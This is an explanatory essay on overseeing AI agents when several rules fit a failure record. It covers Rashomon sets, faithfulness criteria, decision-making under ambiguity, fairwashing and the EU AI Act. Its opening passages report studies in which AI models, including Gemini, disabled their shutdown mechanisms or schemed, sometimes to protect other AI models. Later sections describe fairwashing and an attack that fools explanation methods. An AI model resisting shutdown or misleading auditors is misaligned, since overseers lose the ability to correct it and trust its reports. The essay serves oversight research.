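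Finishing the task and avoiding shutdown may also overlap as motives. Thorstad describes a long-standing argument that self-preservation is useful for many different goals, so agents with any of those goals are likely to pursue it. A model that interferes with shutdown to finish its maths problems fits this argument even if it has no separate drive to survive. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a clear order of priorities can resolve a conflict that the developer has foreseen but might not control a tendency that persists across tasks.

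Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one kind of task in which interference does no serious harm. Later studies in other settings had differing results. Elstner describes a study of scheming, including attempts at self-preservation, in four realistic settings. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was near zero, except for 3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt wording designed to encourage independence and the pursuit of goals could raise the rate greatly, but wording from commercial agent software rarely did.

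However, unusual emphasis on a goal does not seem necessary for a model to resist shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers in California in which the prompts did not stress the task's importance. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when the scenario included another AI model, compared with 1% when it did not. The researchers suggested role-playing, imitation of training data and a real preservation tendency as possible causes, but said they did not know which was right.

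### When a test can't decide

Some features can't vary separately. A repair that changes 20 files must change at least 20 lines, so nobody can test tiny edits across many files. An overseer may be able to get around this by changing the agent's situation instead of the task. For example, to separate the effect of the edit's length from the effect of how much the agent reads, the overseer could give the agent an accurate summary of the relevant files. This reduces the reading but leaves the edit the same. If no such change is possible, the evidence can support only a claim about the two features together.

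Changing one feature at a time can also hide a cause. If the "either" rule is right, shortening a long multi-file repair won't prevent the failure, because the repair still involves several files. An overseer who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that length doesn't matter. To avoid this mistake, the overseer needs to test all four combinations, including long single-file and short multi-file repairs.

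An edit can change more than the researcher intends. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often hard to design a change that isolates one suspected cause. Merging files to create long single-file repairs has the same problem. Researchers can check for this by merging files in short, easy repairs too. If the agent starts failing those, the merging itself is probably causing failures.

An agent may also notice that it is in a test. When the DeepMind team gave no advance instruction, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs included written speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. When the team instructed Gemini to allow shutdown, fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of those included such speculation. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. This doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the behaviour, and a model may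 suspect a test without writing it down.

*Model Incrimination* (2026) offers six settings in which researchers can practise telling a harmful motive from a harmless cause such as confusion. Its procedure starts with listing hypotheses, and "the agent thinks this is a test" should be one of them. For the coding agent, the overseer could use real repairs for the 40 runs and mix the runs into the company's ordinary work, which would make them harder to recognize as tests.

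## Deciding what to do while several explanations remain

The company may have to act before it can test its rules, or after a test that leaves more than one possible. It can act as if one rule were true, combine the rules, or look for an action that works whichever rule is right.

### Picking one rule

Many people would pick the simplest explanation. Rudin argues that in noisy problems this usually doesn't reduce accuracy, because when many models fit about equally well, some are likely to be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a theorem to this effect under certain conditions. For data in tables, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, one small decision tree can often match a large collection of trees. A simple model also helps people find mistakes in the data. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New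 York, complex methods did no better than a simple weighted formula. The team could discuss the formula with the power engineers, whose comments helped correct the dataset.

None of this shows that a simple explanation is more likely to be true. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, says he knows of no serious foundation for that belief, and that nobody seems to have shown that choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to better decisions. Simplicity also can't help the company choose between the "long" and "multi-file" rules, because they are equally simple.

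Another option is to keep the rules that change least when the data change. *MOSS* (2025) describes a procedure called stability selection, which fits rules to many random samples of the data and keeps those that appear in a large enough share of them. This removes rules that depend on a few odd runs. But when two features usually occur together, rules based on either one can fit about equally well, so each is selected less often. Here, which of the four rules fits a sample best depends only on the 12 disputed runs. Those runs are evenly balanced, so each rule would fit best in about a quarter of the samples, and none would be kept if the procedure required a rule to appear in at least half. A stable rule can also be wrong if the failure was caused by a feature nobody recorded, such as missing tests, because no sample would include that feature.

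Prior knowledge has an advantage over both because it adds information missing from the record. Heile and colleagues point out that a full list of good models lets people apply knowledge that would be hard to build into the search. An engineer who knows that the agent loses its edits when it switches files has a reason to favour the "multi-file" rule. The AAAI tutorial *From Underspecification to Alignment* (2026) also recommends choosing the good models that best match people's preferences. But people's preferences aren't evidence about why an agent fails, and some people will prefer the explanation that suits them.

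Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, but a modest assumption can still help a lot. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, respectively. Anyone who can assume that the chance is the same for all three groups can conclude that it is between 50% and 60%. An overseer could narrow down an agent's failure rate in the same way by assuming that it is the same in three departments.

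### Why a faithfulness score may not break the tie

Fidelity can't separate the four rules, since each is right on 85% of the record. Researchers have other scores for how faithfully an explanation reflects a model's behaviour, but the scores can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that say how important each feature was to a single output. They proved that any two of these three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

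- *Infidelity* compares the changes in output that the explanation predicts with the changes that occur. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is how much the output falls when only the features ranked highest remain. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output falls without those features. Higher is better.

The proof is a worked example in which a model has four yes/no features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The table scores three explanations of the output, using the two highest-ranked features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

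| Importance given to features 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 alone produce 7.

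The company could run into the same conflict if someone blames length alone for the failure of a long multi-file repair. If the "either" rule is right, length is enough to make the repair fail, but shortening the repair won't help, so the explanation scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. If the "both" rule is right, the scores are reversed.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion must be justified by the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which gives the principal reasons for the rejection. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One proposed method divides joint effects equally, so it assigns 2 to each of the first two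 factors. A notice with room for two reasons would then list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

This suggests that a company looking for something to change should check what happens when it removes a feature. However, removing features one at a time can miss a cause, as it would under the "either" rule.

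### Averaging and abstaining

An overseer who doesn't want to pick one rule can average them all. Li recommends combining explanations because any explanation simpler than the system it describes must be wrong somewhere, and proves that a shift in the tasks can expose the error. Suppose an explanation's error was within ε₀ of the true model's on the old tasks. If a share λ of the new tasks moves to a region where the explanation's average extra error is δ, its extra error on the new mix is at least λδ − ε₀. For example, suppose the "long" rule is right, but the company uses the "multi-file" rule. On long single-file repairs, the wrong rule would err about 80% of the time and the right one 20%, so δ is 0.6. If such repairs become half of the work, the wrong rule's error will be about 30 percentage points higher than the right rule's.

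Averaging several models doesn't always make predictions more stable. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) measured how often predictions changed when one case was left out of the training data. Averaging a Rashomon set (a group of models that perform about equally well) made unstable classifiers more stable, but only if the models disagreed enough. Averaging models fitted to random parts of the data could make an already stable classifier less stable, because the random sampling added noise.

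An average may also be a result that no rule predicts. If the company shortens 100 long multi-file repairs without reducing the number of files, two rules predict about 10 failures and the other two predict about 80. The average, 45, is useful for calculating an expected cost, but a manager who plans for 45 failures will be wrong whichever rule is true. Manski makes a related point about climate models. The error of an averaged forecast is often smaller than the average error of the individual forecasts, but for squared errors this follows from algebra and doesn't show that the averaged forecast is close to the truth.

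Abstaining means making no prediction where the models conflict. In medical imaging, Lockfisch and colleagues found that predicting only when equally good models agreed improved both accuracy and stability. The method in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) abstains when the models' disagreement passes a threshold, then refers one specific concept to an expert. The company might similarly ask an engineer whether the code has tests, which is much quicker than having the engineer do the repair.

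Abstaining on the 12 disputed repairs in the 400-run record would raise accuracy only from 85% to 86%. On 100 long repairs to a one-file program, abstaining would leave the company with no predictions. It also wouldn't help the company choose a fix for long multi-file repairs, because all four rules predict that those will probably fail.

### Making the models agree

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead edit the models' predictions until they mostly agree. Their three methods all use validation data, meaning cases held back from training.

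*Outlier correction* identifies cases that the models, on average, confidently get wrong. In the training data, it reverses the recorded outcome, and the analyst can then refit the models. In the validation data, it replaces the outcome with the models' average prediction.

*Local patching* finds the validation cases most similar to a new case. If most of the model's errors on those cases are in the same direction, it shifts the model's prediction for the new case by the average of those errors. It cancels the shift if the same change would worsen the predictions for the similar cases.

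*Pairwise reconciliation* works on two models at a time:

1. Find the pair whose predictions differ most on the validation data.
2. Collect the cases where one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's, using whichever direction has more cases.
3. Find which of the two models is less accurate on those cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions for them by z, and keep the change only if it makes them more accurate by a set amount.
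5. Apply the same shift to new cases where the two models differ in the same direction, then start again.

The shift is

z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(m̄ − f̄)

where f̄ is the less accurate model's average prediction on those cases, ȳ is the average outcome, and m̄ is the average prediction of all the models before any editing. The weight λ sets how far the method favours accuracy over agreement.

Haghighat and colleagues tried the methods on four public datasets, with 25 good models for each. They counted how often two models' probabilities differed by more than five percentage points, and compared the methods' accuracy with that of a plain average of the models.

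| Method | Change in disagreement | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Local patching | −19% to −40% | −0.5% to −4.2% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | −91% to −99.8% | −0.7% to +2.6% |
| All three methods together | −88% to −99% | −0.7% to +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation produced nearly all of the improvement. It can't correct a mistake that all the models share, so the researchers recommend adding local patching. Their evidence is that patching brought a 6% to 14% improvement in a measure of how closely predictions match the outcomes of similar cases. But a simple majority vote, which corrects nothing, improved the same measure by more on every dataset. The measure uses absolute errors, so it tends to reward predictions close to 0 or 1.

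Pairwise reconciliation suits a failure model if the overseer only wants a forecast. For example, three of the six long single-file repairs failed. The "long" rule gives such a repair a 79% chance of failure and the "multi-file" rule gives it 11%, which is further from the observed 50%. With λ at 0.5, the method would raise the 11% to about 47%, which is a fair summary of six runs. But the edited rule no longer depends only on the number of files, and the company can't learn from it whether splitting repairs by file would help.

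Local patching would change nothing here, because each rule errs equally often in both directions on those six runs. It may be more useful with a larger record. Outlier correction is the least suitable, because a failed run is usually a real failure by the agent rather than a mistake in the data. If the method reversed the outcomes of all 54 runs that the four rules get wrong together, each rule's accuracy would appear to rise from 85% to 98.5%. But the agent would be no better, and the overseer would have erased the best clues to an unrecorded cause. An overseer should correct an outcome only after confirming that the test was faulty.

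### A decision about 100 repairs

Suppose the company expects 100 more long multi-file repairs, of which about 80 will fail if it does nothing. It can cap length by dividing each repair into short parts that may still involve several files, split by file so that each part changes only one file but may be long, or do both. If a measure removes the true cause of the failures, about 10 repairs will fail. Otherwise, about 80 still will.

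The table shows the total loss under each rule if each measure adds as much loss as 15 failures. The average treats the four rules as equally likely. *Regret* is how much more loss an action leads to than the best action under the true rule.

| Action | "Long" | "Multi-file" | "Both" | "Either" | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 55 |
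| Cap length | 25 | 95 | 25 | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| Split by file | 95 | 25 | 25 | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| Cap and split | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 15 |

Manski recommends first discarding any action that another one always matches or beats. That removes doing nothing, since capping and splitting is better under every rule. Someone with credible probabilities for the rules can then choose the action with the lowest average loss. Otherwise, they can choose the action with the least bad worst case or the smallest maximum regret. All three criteria favour capping and splitting.

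The criteria can also lead to different choices. If the company could apply only one measure to each repair, the worst-case criterion would favour doing nothing, because a worst case of 80 is better than one of 95. The regret criterion would favour capping half of the repairs and splitting the other half, which has a maximum regret of 35. Manski defends such mixtures as a way to limit the damage from either mistake. If the company also chose the halves at random, it could compare them and learn which measure works.

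Prior knowledge can change the choice only if it is strong. Capping length alone beats doing both only if the company is at least 79% sure that the true rule is "long" or "both".

*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) presents a way to find an action that works under every good model. In one example, a restaurant decides how much to order. A decision tree estimates demand from past days that it groups with the day in question, and another good tree may group that day with different ones. The restaurant sets targets, such as a limit on expected cost. The method then finds the order that meets those targets under every tree whose error is within some tolerance of the best tree's, and makes that tolerance as wide as possible. On real demand data, these orders withstood 17.6% more excess error in the trees than orders based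 on the best tree alone. The average of their worst 10% of costs was 8.3% lower, and their average cost did not differ significantly.

If the company's target is a total loss of at most 45, only doing both capping and splitting meets it under all four rules. This holds for any tolerance below 22.5 percentage points, because no other rule based on these two features would join the set. But protecting against every rule can add more loss than it prevents. If each measure added as much loss as 40 failures, doing both would bring the total loss to 90, which is worse than doing nothing.

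### What a test is worth

If the company knew which rule was right, it would take both measures only under the "either" rule and otherwise take just the one it needed. Its expected loss would be (25 + 25 + 25 + 40)/4 = 28.75, compared with 40 for the best untested choice, so a test is worth at most 11.25 failures for every 100 repairs. If the company expects 1,000 such repairs and the measures cost the same per repair, the limit is 112.5 failures.

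The company may need to run only half of the test. It should try some long single-file repairs first, because splitting by file would produce roughly that kind of repair. If most of them succeed, the true rule is "multi-file" or "both", and splitting is enough in either case. If most fail, trying short multi-file repairs is worth up to another 7.5 failures, because the company would learn whether capping alone is enough.

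When each measure costs as much as 40 failures, the expected loss is 80 for doing nothing, 85 for one measure and 90 for both, so without a test the company should do nothing. Knowing the true rule would cut the expected loss to 57.5, so a test is worth up to 22.5, twice as much as before. A test's value peaks at 26.25 when each measure costs 35, where all four actions have the same expected loss. It falls to zero when each costs 70, because no result could then justify either measure.

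### The causal assumption behind the table

The record contains no repair that the company shortened on purpose. Manski's analysis of untried treatments implies that, without further assumptions, capping length could leave anywhere from 0 to 100 failures. To narrow this to 10 or 80, the company must assume that one of the four rules identifies the cause, that shortening a repair changes nothing else that matters, and that a divided repair fails as a whole only 10% of the time. If each repair were split into three parts that each failed independently 10% of the time, about 27 of the 100 repairs would fail.

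All four rules might also be wrong. If the agent fails because the code has no tests, neither measure will help, and doing both will lead to a loss of 110 instead of 80. Doing both still has the lower expected loss if the chance of this is below about 57%. But an overseer can make that calculation only for a possibility someone has thought of. Manski acknowledges that decision theory doesn't deal with causes nobody has listed.

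### Using an explanation to predict, or believing that it names the cause

Some researchers think an explanation deserves trust if it works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a "pragmatic" school of interpretability, whose members judge methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Li similarly argues that an explanation should improve predictions, because otherwise it may just be a story that fits the data. On this view, the company can use the "long" rule while it predicts well, without asking whether length causes the failures.

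Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there and fail later. The "long" and "multi-file" rules predict ordinary repairs equally well, and only one of them can be right about the program written as one enormous file. To say what kind of evidence a claim needs, they use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

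| Level | The company's claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Long repairs fail more often | The record |
| Intervention | Shortening repairs would reduce failures | Trials that shorten repairs |
| Counterfactual | This repair would have succeeded if it had been shorter | Trials, plus a model of what else would have stayed the same |

Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

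Each side is right about some decisions. The company needs only an association to estimate how many repairs will fail next month, to choose which ones a person should check, or to stop a run that looks likely to fail. These uses are safe while the agent and its mix of tasks stay much the same. The company needs to believe the explanation is causal when it plans to change something the explanation names, for example by capping length or buying better search tools. So does a regulator that orders a developer to remove the source of a failure. Blaming a particular failure on the engineer who assigned such a long repair requires the counterfactual claim that a shorter one would have succeeded, and no general rule about repairs can establish that.

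The company can cap and split repairs without believing any one rule, as long as it thinks it likely enough that one of the four is causal. But it won't learn which one. All four rules predict that short single-file repairs will mostly succeed, so a fall in failures to 10 would fit every rule. Under three of the four, the company would be using a measure it doesn't need. To find out which measures it needs, it would have to drop one at a time on a random share of the repairs.

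## What goes wrong when only one explanation is reported, and what to report instead

Suppose the overseer of the 400-run record tells the company's managers only that the agent fails on repairs involving several files, and that this rule is right on 85% of the recorded runs. The 85% figure is correct, but three other rules fit the record equally well, and the managers have no way of knowing that.

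An overseer may report only one explanation by honest error, because they fitted one model and never looked for others. Or someone may find several explanations and report the one that suits them. The two reports may be identical, so readers can't tell which they have unless they know how the overseer arrived at the explanation.

### Honest error

The managers will probably respond by splitting repairs by file, which won't help if length is the real cause. They may also use the rule to decide which repairs an engineer should check. This works well on the 400 recorded runs, where the rule flags 156 runs, including 123 of the 150 failures. But it flags none of the 100 long repairs to the one-file program, so if length is the cause, most of those will fail unchecked. A report that also listed the "long" rule would have given the managers a reason to test a few of these repairs first.

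Readers may also mistake the 85%, which measures how often the rule predicts the outcome, for the chance that the rule identifies the cause. If exactly one of the four rules is right and no evidence favours one over the others, that chance is only 25%. It is lower still if the cause might be something nobody recorded.

### Different people, different explanations

*Slice discovery* programs search for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, and a person then describes what the cases in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The model's task was to detect objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli in photographs. Two slice discovery programs produced 40 groups of photographs, and the researchers added 20 groups of random errors for comparison. Fifteen computer science students each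 looked at 12 groups and wrote one hypothesis about each, such as that the model missed broccoli on pizza.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for the groups of random errors, and 49% and 73% for the two programs.

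Three people saw each group. For the groups that the programs produced, all three wrote the same hypothesis only 25% of the time, and each wrote a different one 30% of the time. Different hypotheses can both be correct, so this doesn't mean that most people were wrong. But a company that asks only one analyst won't find out whether a colleague would have written a different hypothesis.

A good fit also did not show that a hypothesis was correct. Among the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the checked hypotheses about the programs' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs look for errors. A group might contain the pizzas on which the model missed the broccoli but leave out many others on which the model found it.

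The study is small, and the model and programs are now old. Its method of checking is still useful, because anyone with a hypothesis about where a model fails can test it on cases other than the ones that suggested it.

### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

People who oversee agents are often confident in wrong judgements. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to produce six short functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that had a recorded result. They handed over faulty code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in it at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

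In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participants did more checking than the study required, but much of it could not have revealed the defect because many ran tests that both correct and faulty code would pass. In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. An example without a refund gives the same total whether or not the code has this defect. A discriminating test would use a charge with an equal refund, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return the full charge.

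Participants who fixed a defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed one, and they rated their own checking as more thorough. Readers of a failure report will therefore learn more from a list of the tests run than from the overseer's stated confidence. The rate of missed defects may not apply to other work, because the researchers planted the defects and the share participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

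A clearer presentation can even make the problem worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied 12 employees of a technology company who judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The employees saw the agent's usual log for every question. For half of the questions, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had marked as met. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the log alone and 37 of 48 with the list added, a very small difference.

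With the new display, participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the new display. Each average comes from only 11 answers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A plausible reason for the effect is that the ticks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so the display still ticked requirements that the agent wrongly thought it had met. Some participants also accepted answers because the steps seemed reasonable. A single tidy rule with a high fidelity score might reassure managers in the same way.

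### Fairwashing

Selection is easiest to study where the person choosing the explanation has an obvious motive. *Fairwashing* means giving people the false impression that a system is fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company can do it by choosing among surrogate models. Their program, LaundryML, automates most of the work:

1. Collect the system's decisions about a group of people, such as those who have complained.
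2. Search for short rule lists that reproduce those decisions, with a penalty for lists that favour one group, such as men.
3. Repeat the search with different penalties and keep the best lists from each.
4. Choose a list that looks fair and still matches most of the decisions.
5. Present that list as the explanation of how the system decides.

The search gives each list a score, where lower is better:

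score = (1 − β) × share of decisions the list gets wrong + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Here unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a particular prediction, such as a high income. A larger β gives more weight to looking fair and less to matching the system, and λ penalizes long lists.

Aïvodji and colleagues produced 600 lists for each of two datasets. From the lists with at most half of the original system's unfairness, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

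| Prediction | Fidelity of the chosen list | Gap in the original system | Gap in the chosen list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (men and women) | 90.8% | 13 points | 5.8 points |
| Reoffending within two years (by race) | 74.8% | 17 points | 8.0 points |

The system makes the same decisions throughout, and only its description changes. The first result shows how much a list can shrink the apparent gap while still matching about 91% of the system's decisions. If the two groups were the same size, a list could close 7.2 points of the gap by changing its predictions for 7.2% of one group, or 3.6% of everyone. The chosen list's predictions differed from the system's decisions for 9.2% of people, more than this would require. The second result is less impressive because its description is wrong about one decision in four.

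The method also worked for individual complaints. The researchers selected women who had a low income prediction and for whom the system's decisions about similar people showed a gap of more than 5 points. For each woman, LaundryML could find a rule list that agreed with the system's decision about her and showed no gap.

Two years later, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested more kinds of systems, surrogates and definitions of fairness in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). Using simple weighted formulas as surrogates, they could at least halve the unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on four datasets. The 90% figure is from data on credit card defaults, where the original systems had gaps of only about 1 to 4 points, so there was little to hide. The 81% figure is from the data on reoffending, where the gaps were largest.

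Testing such a surrogate on people whom the company did not use when choosing it usually failed to expose it, because the surrogates were usually about as faithful and as fair on new people. Checking whether it still fit after the company updated its system usually failed too. For example, one surrogate that matched a neural network's predictions 95% of the time also matched those of three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time.

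Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity, much as model class reliance gives the range for a feature's importance. If the range is wide, a single surrogate is weak evidence of how fair the system is. An auditor who has the system's decisions and knows each person's group can do better by calculating the system's unfairness directly, without a surrogate.

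An explanation of an agent's failures offers the same opportunity. If improving how the coding agent handles several files at once would be expensive, its developer could report the "long" rule, which leaves it to customers to shorten their repairs. The fidelity of 85% would be accurate, and nobody would have altered any data. The developer might not even intend to mislead, since an engineer who stops searching after finding a convenient rule has also selected an explanation.

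### Whether an auditor can detect it

The problem is easier to detect when the reported explanation is false than when it is one of several that fit. In 2019 Slack and colleagues published an attack that produces false explanations, using a model that decides cases about real people by race or gender. Explanation methods such as SHAP alter a person's features and measure how the prediction changes, which creates combinations of features that no real person has. The model detects these artificial cases and uses a harmless feature to decide them, so the method reports that the harmless feature matters most.

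*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called AXE that avoids artificial cases. For each person, AXE takes the features the explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the data who are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision about that person from the model's decisions about these neighbours. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that are right. If the model decides by race, neighbours of the same race will usually get the same decision, but neighbours who share only the harmless feature often won't.

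Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected the attack 100% of the time, based on ten versions of the attack across three datasets, one about credit and two about crime. For each version, the researchers hand-built explanations that each marked a single feature as important, and AXE always scored the true one above the false ones. On the credit data, one true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68. Two older tests that rely on altered cases failed in three and seven of the ten versions, respectively. Even if the ten versions had been independent, ten successes would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 70%.

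The researchers also knew which feature each model used, and nearly every decision depended on that feature. AXE would be much less useful for the company's record, because length and the number of files predict the agent's failures equally well, so AXE would give them the same score.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), examines selection among explanations that are all valid. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have altered a decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender says it prefers explanations that change as few things as possible, so by its own rule it should have given her the second one. The paper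 defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the rule the provider is supposed to follow.

An auditor can detect more when the provider discloses more. With the full code and settings, the auditor can rerun the procedure and check whether the provider followed its stated rule. Even this check can miss violations if the sample is small. In one test, a provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases showed no discrepancies, and the first 100 showed eight. At a rate of 8%, a random sample of ten would contain no discrepancies about 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

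If the provider doesn't disclose its random seeds, ordinary variation between runs can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes, so it looked better by the measure that an auditor might use to detect the selection. An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting it. The main exception is when an explanation is one that the stated kind of model could never produce.

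Even with full access, an overseer may not be able to tell whether a provider generated many explanations, picked one, and only then announced a rule that ranks it first. Reproducing the result shows that the stated procedure can produce this explanation, but not that the provider chose the procedure before seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend preventing such selection rather than trying to detect it afterwards. They propose that providers declare their settings and random seeds in advance, and that each industry agree on a standard procedure.

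Unlike the rejected applicant, an auditor who has the record of an agent's runs can search for rival rules that explain its failures without the developer's help. In the company's record, the auditor would find all four. A right to see the runs would therefore do more to prevent selective reporting than a right to see the developer's explanation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. A coding agent that repairs ordinary business software would probably not be high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and simplified the documentation that smaller companies must produce. The National Law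 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponed duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Three parts of the Act bear on explanations:

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Technical documentation that covers the developer's design choices and assumptions, the system's known limitations, and signed and dated test reports | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
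| Article 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation, for a person whom a decision seriously affects, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so the Act's general starting date seems to apply to it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed chapter, so the article will probably have little effect before December 2027.

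None of the three provisions expressly requires a company to look for rival explanations or disclose them, so a company might be able to meet these requirements with one faithful explanation even if an equally faithful one contradicts it. Under Article 86, a lender could tell an applicant that missed payments were the main reason for a rejection, and the wording wouldn't oblige it to add that a short credit history explains the system's decisions equally well. A court might decide that an explanation isn't meaningful if the lender knew of a contrary one, but the lender could avoid knowing by not looking for other explanations.

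Article 14 is harder to satisfy by reporting only one explanation. A person who knows only the "multi-file" rule doesn't understand the agent's limitations well enough to see that the repairs to the one-file program are in doubt. Annex IV falls somewhere in between. Since the documentation must include the test reports, a developer that tested several rival explanations would have trouble justifying a file that left out the results, but a developer that tested only one would have no other results to include.

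Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that accuracy can't justify a claim about a hidden cause. Suppose o stands for everything in the record and z for the cause that nobody observed. Any theory q about how they are related gives a joint distribution

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

and every such theory implies the same p(o). Even someone who knew p(o) exactly could not use it to choose between the theories. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that an institution should have to state the assumptions or extra evidence by which it excludes the alternatives. The Act already covers part of this, since Article 10 deals with assumptions about what a system's data measure. They propose an explicit duty to justify each claim on which an important decision relies, which would close the gap that a company can now exploit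 by not looking.

### What a failure report should contain

A report can avoid most of these faults by describing the search as well as its result. The table shows what the overseer could write about the 400-run record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and record | 400 repairs by one version of the agent in one harness; a failure is a repair that does not pass the software's own checks |
| Model class | All 16 rules that use two yes/no features |
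| Features | Whether the repair is long; whether it changes more than one file. Nobody recorded whether the code had automated tests |
| Tolerance | 8 percentage points, based on the number of runs and fixed before fitting |
| Rivals found | Four rules, each right on 340 of 400 runs; the search was complete |
| What all the rules share | Long multi-file repairs usually fail, and short single-file repairs usually succeed |
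| Disputed cases | 12 runs in the record, and all 100 planned repairs to the one-file program |
| Tests run | None so far; 20 long single-file and 20 short multi-file repairs start next week |
| Recommendation | Until the results arrive, cap the length of repairs and also split them by file, because this should work under any of the four rules |
| Who chose, and why | The overseer chose the features and the recommendation; the developer supplied the record and would have to pay for any change to the agent |

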